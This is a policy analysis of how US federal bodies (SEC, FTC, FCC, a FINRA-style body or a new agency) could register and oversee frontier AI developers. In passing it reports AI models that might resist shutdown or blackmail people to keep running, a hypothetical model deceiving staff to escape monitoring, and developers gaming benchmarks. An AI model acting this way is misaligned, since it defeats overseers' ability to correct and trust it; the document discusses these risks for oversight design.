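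The bill's wording is less clear than its aim. A state could argue that a law already in force does not impose "new" obligations. New York could also argue that a list of company names and owners falls outside all three areas, because the bill mentions registration only in a passage about outside checks on developers. Courts would have to settle both points.

If Section 9 did preempt the state laws, it could leave a gap in oversight. It has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. But large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and register, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open the channel for incident reports. For several months, a company that lost control of a model might not have to report the incident to either a state office or the new federal one. Congress could prevent this by delaying preemption until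 the federal duties begin.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchases. California's Attorney General could probably continue his case against OpenAI, because the case relies on ordinary consumer-protection and nuisance law.

The Senate had already rejected a broader block on state AI laws in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a spending bill. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year version in the June 2026 draft, warning that technology companies would use it in court to attack state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had sponsored a frontier bill in his state, said at a debate in December that "three years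 is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The block in the FRONTIER Act would cover fewer subjects but never expire.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the same debate for one standard that companies could follow in every state. He was especially concerned about the cost to smaller businesses, but that has little bearing on a law that starts at 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent billions. His association estimates that preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.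 The figure also concerns state AI laws in general.

A stronger argument for a single standard is that a few specialists would otherwise spend their time preparing similar reports for several governments. A company could have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the federal government, under different deadlines and definitions. Congress could create one form that every government accepted, which would reduce that burden without abolishing the state laws. California already lets its emergency agency recognise an equivalent federal reporting rule.

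On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the block on state laws with a federal floor. The bill would override state laws that protect the public less than it does and leave stronger ones in force. The outline did not include legislative text, so it is unclear who would compare state laws with the bill, or whether they would compare whole statutes or single provisions.

Whether a judge compares single provisions or whole statutes matters because none of the state laws is stronger than the bill on every point. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the bill gives them 72 hours. New York recovers more of its oversight costs from developers than the bill would, but its fines for unregistered companies are much lower. If single provisions are compared, New York could keep its fees but lose its fines. If whole statutes are compared, the judge would have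 to decide which kind of protection mattered more.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

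Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Besides the federal floor, the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would add to the administrator's technical work.

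Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, is drafting a rival bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a federal floor. He would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce.

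Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place is unlikely to meet that description. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

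## Existing federal disclosure regulators: the SEC, the FTC and the FCC

The FRONTIER Act would create a new office to register frontier developers, but three federal commissions already oversee what companies disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what companies must tell investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues businesses that deceive consumers, and it can order companies to answer its questions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications networks. In December 2025 President Trump told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models, although the FCC has the weakest legal claim of the three to set one.

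### How securities registration works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The statement describes the company's business, finances, owners and managers, and the risks to investors. SEC staff read it and send questions, and the company revises it. Sales can begin only once the statement takes effect. The staff check whether the company has disclosed enough, but they don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. Securities registration therefore makes a company wait, as licensing does, without giving the SEC control over how it runs its business.

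Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The SEC lets a company keep its drafts private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, at an offer price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). SEC staff had almost five months to question the company in private, and the public had just over three weeks to read the filing before trading began.

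Securities law has no compute threshold, and it can fail to cover a leading developer for as long as private investors are willing to fund it. OpenAI, for example, does not plan to list until 2027. Among frontier developers devoted to AI, Anthropic was the first to list. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company to do so, but SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, sold shares to the public in June, and Google's parent has been listed for years.

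### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that a model used to build its successor might pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw the model.

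New York's disclosure statement requires nothing like this. The S-1 also shows more clearly who controls the company. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of it, but they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. New York requires a publicly traded company to name only owners of 50% or more, so its register might not show who controls Anthropic.

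Still, a reader of securities filings would learn more about AI in general than about any one model. The rules do not specifically require companies to disclose a model's training compute or test results, so companies include them only if investors would care.

### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so a danger to other people is material only if it might also reduce the value of the shares. Before Anthropic published its S-1, the website The State of AI predicted that the company would present catastrophic risk as a matter of regulation, reputation and legal liability.

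Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation, which "could adversely affect our business". SpaceX had similarly described Grok's ability to make sexual images of people without their consent as a possible cause of "reputational damage", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

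In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's S-1 is much calmer in tone. thezvi complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Limited liability explains much of this, because a shareholder can lose only what the shares cost, however many people a model harms. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Once the company ran out of money, the victims would bear the rest of the loss, which no securities rule requires a company to estimate.

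Share prices are no better at measuring the risk that AI kills everyone. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if that happened, so an investor choosing between them can ignore the risk.

Securities law can also leave less extreme accidents undisclosed. An accident that caused $1 billion of damage, which California treats as catastrophic, would probably be material to Anthropic because of the lawsuits and lost customers, even though that sum is less than 0.1% of the company's value at the offer price. But if a model deceived the company's staff to escape monitoring, and they caught it before anyone was harmed, SB 53 could require a report to California's emergency agency while securities law required nothing.

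Congress could tell the SEC to collect information about harm to outsiders, as it did in 2010 when it ordered the SEC to make listed companies disclose their use of minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court later struck down part of the resulting rule because it forced companies to describe their products in the government's terms. A public AI register that made developers label their models "unsafe" could meet the same objection, but a list of names and test dates probably would not.

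The SEC's accountants could readily check whether a developer had met the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test. Its staff also know how to review a draft and ask for missing information, although staff who have never tested a model may not notice that a test is missing. The main advantage of using the SEC is that shareholders can sue over false statements, though this does not help with confidential filings. Courts have let such suits proceed against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. The SEC could also supervise an industry body that did the technical work, as it does for stockbrokers.

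### How the FTC can enforce a safety promise

The FTC can already act against an AI developer that misleads the public about safety, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it presumes that explicit claims affect consumers' choices.

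Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework that outside experts will test every model before release, and then releases one without that testing. The FTC could argue that the company had misled customers who relied on the promise. It has made the same argument about companies that break their privacy policies for more than two decades.

The FTC typically responds to a company's first deception by obtaining an order telling it to stop, and can seek large civil penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled charges over deceptive privacy claims in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A frontier developer could therefore escape a fine for its first broken promise, which is a serious weakness if breaking that promise causes a disaster.

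The FTC can't use this power against a company that has promised nothing. California law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though they can keep its promises vague. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Companies that follow this advice may make more accurate promises, but fewer of them.

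On 29 September 2026, technology leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A signature alone may not support an FTC case. But a company that advertised to customers that it was complying, when it was not, would be making the kind of deceptive claim that Section 5 of the FTC Act covers.

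The FTC's authority over deceptive practices is harder to apply to confidential filings. Consumers don't read the quarterly risk summaries that developers send to California or New York, so a false summary would not ordinarily deceive them. If the FTC ran a confidential register, it would want a separate law against false filings.

### Ordering companies to report

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business and practices, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for a study of investments in AI developers. It gave them 45 days to answer questions about their agreements, their competitors and who had a say in new products.

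The FTC might be able to create a simple federal register by using its power to order annual reports. Each frontier developer would have to list its models, their training compute and any safety tests. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. The United States has about five to ten frontier developers, so the FTC might be able to avoid that step.

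The FTC could also ask for copies of what developers file elsewhere. Its 2024 orders covered information that the companies had given to other governments, including foreign ones, in related inquiries. A similar order might bring together the incident reports that developers file in California, New York and the European Union.

But Section 6(b) is designed for studies. It does not require a company to notify the FTC when it crosses the compute threshold, so FTC staff would have to work out whom to ask. A report due in 45 days would also be of little use while a model is out of control. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the 2024 orders, but later commissioners could stop issuing them, so a register built this way would be nearly as easy to end as Biden's reporting scheme.

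### The inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC had started the inquiry in the summer. A senior official told ABC News that it concerned unfair or deceptive acts as well as potential harm to consumers.

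Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Unlike the 2024 orders, these demands are part of an investigation that could lead to a case against the companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and statements about privacy. The request for marketing materials suggests investigators are comparing what the companies promised with what they did. The source also expected the FTC to seek testimony from top executives. The agency confirmed the inquiry but did not say whether it had found any violation.

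The inquiry shows that the FTC can demand internal evidence from a frontier developer, which New York's new office may have to leave to the state's Attorney General. But the inquiry came late, since OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, before the public knew of any FTC interest. Other developers may have had incidents that they never disclosed. An investigator can ask better questions if a register already shows which models exist and what has gone wrong with them, which is a reason to give the FTC access to a register even if another body keeps it.

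### The FCC and the December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the FCC to consider a single national reporting and disclosure rule for AI developers that would override conflicting state laws, according to *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The order seeks a "minimally burdensome" national policy, so it is meant as much to displace state requirements as to collect information. It does not specify what developers would have to disclose.

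FCC Chair Brendan Carr welcomed the instruction, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*. The next day he said the agency would begin the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

The FCC had already raised the subject in September 2025, when it asked, as part of an inquiry into speeding up the construction of wired networks, whether state AI laws might stop companies from providing telecommunications services. It took comments from 17 November to 17 December and replies into January 2026. It is unclear how far the FCC has since taken the separate proceeding that Trump requested. New York was still preparing to enforce its own register in November 2026, and Congress was still arguing over preemption, which suggests that no FCC standard had displaced the state laws by then.

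The legal argument in the wired-networks inquiry relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act. Under Section 253(a), states may not prohibit companies from offering telecommunications services, and 253(d) lets the FCC preempt state rules that do so, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption* explains. Industry groups urged the FCC to read these provisions as giving it broad power over state AI requirements that could interfere with such services, according to PYMNTS. For example, a phone company might use AI to route traffic or find faults, and a state ban on that use could in theory make the company's service impossible.

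A group of 23 attorneys general replied that their AI laws have nothing to do with running a network. The laws cover areas such as scams, AI systems that set rents and a consumer's right to opt out of automated decisions, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Colorado's Phil Weiser, who leads the group, threatened to sue over Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups argued that Congress had never given the FCC authority to preempt state AI rules.

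The states have the stronger case, at least on frontier registers. Asking an AI developer for its address and owners, as New York will, does not stop anyone from offering telephone service. Since *Loper Bright*, the FCC also cannot expect a court to defer to its reading of an unclear statute. Even if the industry's reading were right, it would only let the FCC remove state rules. To require filings from Anthropic or OpenAI, the agency would need separate authority over companies that make AI models, and a president cannot create that by executive order. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* makes a similar complaint about the order, describing the FCC's authority as "yet-to-be specified".

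If Congress gave it the authority, the FCC would bring some relevant experience. It collects confidential reports from telephone companies about serious network outages, so its staff are used to handling urgent and sensitive incident reports. They would still have to learn how AI models fail.

### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, the usual reason for giving a politically sensitive job to a commission was its independence. A president could fire the head of a department at will, but under federal law could remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026.

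In March 2025 Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld limits on the president's power to fire FTC commissioners because the Supreme Court then thought the agency's work was closer to that of a legislature or a court. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

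The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The same likely applies to the SEC and the FCC, because both write and enforce rules and neither has ever had an explicit removal protection in its statute. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

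The FTC's AI inquiry shows why the president's power to dismiss commissioners matters for a register. Trump could now dismiss them for pressing the inquiry too hard, or for not pressing a company he disliked hard enough, though nothing public suggests that he has interfered. He has called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", and FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget.

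The Court left a narrow exception possible for a body that exercises no executive power. An office that only studied developers' voluntary filings and advised Congress might qualify. One that wrote binding filing rules or fined companies almost certainly would not, and one that only ordered companies to file could be a borderline case. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a president can directly remove a lower official appointed by a department head. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be such an official, though the president can already remove the Secretary of Commerce, who would make the appointment.

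A commission still differs from a single official in the Commerce Department. The Senate confirms each commissioner, the commissioners have to vote, and those who disagree can publish their reasons. These procedures make political pressure easier to see, but a president who has fired the other party's members faces less disagreement inside the commission.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority for its decisions. On a commission balanced between the parties, the second rule would require at least one member from the minority to agree. That would limit a president's control over which developers the commission punished, but slow its decisions. It would also let the Senate paralyse the commission by refusing to confirm members, so that developers would still have to file but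 the commission could not vote to punish those that did not.

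## A new body: an industry-funded overseer or a dedicated public agency

The SEC, the FTC and the FCC would all have to learn about frontier models almost from scratch. One alternative is a new body that AI developers would fund and help run, under a public agency's supervision. Its advocates model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Another alternative is a new government agency whose main job is AI. Congress had created neither by the start of December 2026.

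### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation. The securities industry funds and partly governs it, and it makes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's supervision. Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA, and members' fees pay for its staff. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to *Advancing FINRA's Mission with AI* by Cook, its chief executive. FINRA examiners inspect each firm every few years, and other staff bring disciplinary cases. A panel hears each case and a second panel hears any appeal, whereas most federal agencies use a single judge, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*.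 A firm that loses can then appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA can fine or expel members, and for most brokers expulsion means leaving the business.

The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to or delete them. It once had less control. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door", as Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. The industry's self-policing left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over rules and punishments.

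### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, called for an American standards body for frontier AI along the same lines. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Google had published a similar plan in June, so he was arguing for a form of regulation that his own company had already proposed.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would update its tests perhaps every three months. Eventually it would write secret tests of its own, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its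 developer could release it in the United States, which would amount to licensing.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 3,200 firms, by law | Developers of frontier models, voluntarily at first |
| Funding | Member firms | Mostly the AI industry |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from the industry | A majority of independent members, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers |
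| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government, with no agency named |
| Main work | Inspecting firms and punishing misconduct | Testing models before release |

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers became serious enough.

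Hassabis's proposal would count a model as "Frontier-class" if it scored well enough on benchmarks, with no compute threshold. The body would choose these standard tests of ability and keep them up to date. This rule could cover a small but capable model such as o1-mini. But nobody can know a model's score before it is trained, so the rule would not give officials a list of planned training runs. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which may attract companies while review is voluntary. Once review became compulsory, a company in a hurry to release a model would have a reason to make it score badly.

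Thomas would start with the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and let the supervising agency change it. He worries that existing members would otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves, because it determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules. Under Hassabis's proposal, the new body would set the benchmarks itself.

### The plan that would report to the SEC

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies wanted something more predictable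 than the export-control letter to Anthropic in June. The plan would have let both industries help set the standards.

It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. Supervising a body that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons would be a very different job from protecting investors.

The plan has made little visible progress since then. Le360 (2026) reports that the administration set up a process for evaluating new models in early August, but companies take part voluntarily and officials have not explained how it works. In September Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Critics also complain of regulatory capture in the kind of body he had helped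 to plan. In December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas policymakers had "floated".

### Pay, speed and shared tests

An industry-funded body could pay for expertise that a government office can't afford. Thomas says a very good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. At that salary, the $100 million a year proposed for CAISI in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have paid for about 100 engineers, with nothing left for computers.

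The second advantage is speed. FINRA (2023) told Congress that self-regulation lets it adapt its oversight to fast-changing markets, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. The supervising agency would still have to approve every binding rule, which would limit the gain. The gain would be largest for the tests themselves, if the rules let staff replace an outdated test without a new approval.

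An industry might also work quickly only until it had rules it found acceptable. Thomas therefore wants the supervisor to be able to demand a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and to write its own if the industry's response is inadequate. He expects companies to prefer drafting the rule themselves.

Shared testing may be the strongest argument of the three. Outside testers now see a model on whatever terms its developer allows, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A common body could give every model the same tests, which would make the results comparable. It could also help developers who need to delay a release to fix a fault. A developer that delays alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, but it would lose fewer if the delay applied to everyone. Thomas adds that members would want the body to examine their rivals closely, since each rule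 is cheaper for some companies to follow than for others.

Thomas also sees the body as a partial answer to *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the president dismiss members of the FTC at will. A president could still dismiss the officials who supervise a private body, but not its board. This protection is limited because those officials could veto board candidates and change the body's rules. Thomas would require the officials to give reasons and let courts review their actions.

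### Whether the companies would run their own regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. FINRA is exposed to this risk, and an AI equivalent would be more exposed because it would collect fees from only a handful of companies, while FINRA collects them from thousands.

Thomas would instead collect the money from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would dilute the influence of developers that rent their computers, but it would do less to limit Google's influence, because Google both builds frontier models and sells computing power.

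His board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones, and the member companies would elect the industry governors together. An independent candidate would need majority support from both groups of governors. He thinks governors chosen this way would command respect across the industry, but the rule would also let the industry governors block any independent candidate they expected to be tough.

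Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that a well-balanced board is enough. They compare an evaluator that depends on developers for funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, yet critics worry that the public governors' own conflicts of interest may gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

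Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work, and the money, into three parts:

- Deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. No AI company's money should pay for this.
- Building shared testing tools. Developers could fund this through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks.
- Testing the models. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do this, for example the research organisation RAND together with a civil-rights nonprofit.

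Developers would also have to promise money and access to their models together, for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally, which Hassabis's pre-release review would miss. This design is better than a single industry-funded body, but the first part still needs funding. That could come from Congress or charitable donors, though neither is as dependable as a compulsory fee.

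FINRA's record gives some support to the worry about capture. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers even with the SEC behind it, and warned that an AI version without a public agency behind it would be even weaker. Better Markets has long complained about brokers with extensive disciplinary records. After years of pressure to deal with them, FINRA proposed extra controls in 2018, which Better Markets called too weak, as InvestmentNews reported in *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers* (2018).

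FINRA has since become gentler. It is moving some firms from inspections every four years to every six, and now normally gives advance notice, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. It also asked two outside reviewers with ties to the industry to examine its enforcement programme. In its response, FINRA (2026) said it aims to deal with risks before discipline becomes necessary, while remaining ready to punish firms vigorously. A cooperative approach may work well when most mistakes are honest and repairable, but an AI developer may be unable to repair the damage from a catastrophic accident.

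Other critics think FINRA has too much power and too little accountability. *Reforming FINRA* (Burton, 2017) calls it largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public. At a 2023 hearing, Representative Ann Wagner, a Republican, criticised it as both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). Both complaints can be true, since a regulator can be harsh with small firms and lenient with large ones.

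An AI body might still succeed. With fewer than a dozen members, it could examine each one continuously, which FINRA cannot do with 3,200. But its staff would deal with the same few companies every day and would probably look to them for their next jobs. Nguyen and colleagues want to make testing a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for service and rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't treat it as only a step toward a job at a developer.

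### The need for an antitrust exception

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by several companies to delay their best products could look like a cartel. According to Le360, even a body that the AI industry set up voluntarily would therefore need a law to protect it. FINRA has that protection because federal law authorised it and the SEC supervises it.

Thomas identifies a way to start without new legislation. The president could use the Defense Production Act, on which Biden based his reporting scheme, to sponsor an antitrust-exempt voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards. The standards would not bind a company that stayed out of the agreement and did not want government contracts.

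In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow certain conversations about safety between competitors. Days later, Bessent told the House committee that AI companies were seeking a "liability exemption" and that Congress should refuse. He seems to have conflated two requests. Permission to talk to competitors does not stop a victim from suing after an accident, and Congress could grant that permission while refusing a liability exemption.

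### How much a private body may decide

The Constitution limits Congress's ability to delegate government power to private parties. Courts have let private bodies help with regulation when public officials keep the final say. They demand more supervision when the body has more power over companies that did not agree to obey it.

In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington applied this idea to FINRA in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through a fast-track procedure. The court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's ordinary work in place. The court focused on expulsion because it can end a firm's business.

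Blocking a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars, so a court might well treat it the same way. If so, a public agency would have to examine the evidence before the ban took effect. The SEC has no staff who could judge a dispute about a model's hacking ability, and Thomas notes that it also lacks arrangements for handling the classified material involved. The government would have paid a private body for expertise and would still need its own experts to check the result.

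Frazier thinks this presents Congress with a dilemma. Under loose supervision, a private body exercises public power without being accountable for it, but tighter supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He expects the government to take a little more control of an AI body each time something goes wrong, as it did with FINRA.

His solution is for private bodies to develop tests and carry out audits, while a public agency keeps every decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release. Under this division, a compulsory register belongs with the public agency because it requires companies to disclose information.

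Frazier would also create several specialised bodies instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department, so each supervisor would know its subject. CAISI would decide which models each body covered. But a frontier model is dangerous in several fields, so its developer might need approval from several bodies. Frazier admits that companies might also try to choose the most lenient body.

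### Test results that are state secrets

Someone examining a frontier AI model may find a method of attacking a power grid that no foreign government knows about. FINRA examiners may find evidence of fraud, but Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. The new body would also see unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

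They warn that if the intelligence agencies control the body too closely, it becomes an extension of them without the protections that normally apply to them. They also warn that if the agencies stay too far away, nobody examines the most dangerous abilities, and the United States may first learn about them from an enemy.

Their remedy is to settle the arrangements before the first secret finding. A small group of intelligence staff with security clearance would tell the testers about real threats but would not write the tests. The results would have three levels: an unclassified rating for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of any dangerous ability. They want these levels in place from the first day because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

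Secrecy also affects who can join. Thomas would keep foreign developers out because their staff could not get clearance for the most sensitive tests, though he would still make them follow the rules. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since countries such as Japan and South Korea may not trust ratings from a body funded by American companies. A classified report would be hard to share with those governments or groups.

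They also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, partly because its developer may change it after the test. They would instead have the body certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, and say openly that its early results are provisional.

### The case for a dedicated agency

The idea of a dedicated AI agency is older than the FINRA plan. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which developers of advanced general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, but Congress enacted neither proposal.

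Amodei has proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. The AI Now Institute explains that such power forces companies to cooperate. A drug company cannot sell a medicine without the Food and Drug Administration's approval, whereas the largest technology companies can treat a Federal Trade Commission penalty as a cost of doing business.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's December 2026 proposal is broader. Their expert agency would require safety testing and transparency from AI developers, and would also promote competition and protect personal data. Frontier companies train their models on data from the web and sell them through cloud services, search engines and app stores, and Congress never properly regulated those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt". Laws aimed at a few frontier developers may be necessary,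 but they think each one adds to the debt as long as there is no strong public body to administer it.

Their best argument is that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under a public agency, and AI has no comparable body of law. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) likewise accepts self-regulation as only part of the answer. Thomas's own plan needs a statute and would turn part of CAISI into a full supervising agency. Both camps therefore need Congress to give a public office real power and real experts. They mainly disagree about whether that office should do the testing and write the first draft of the rules.

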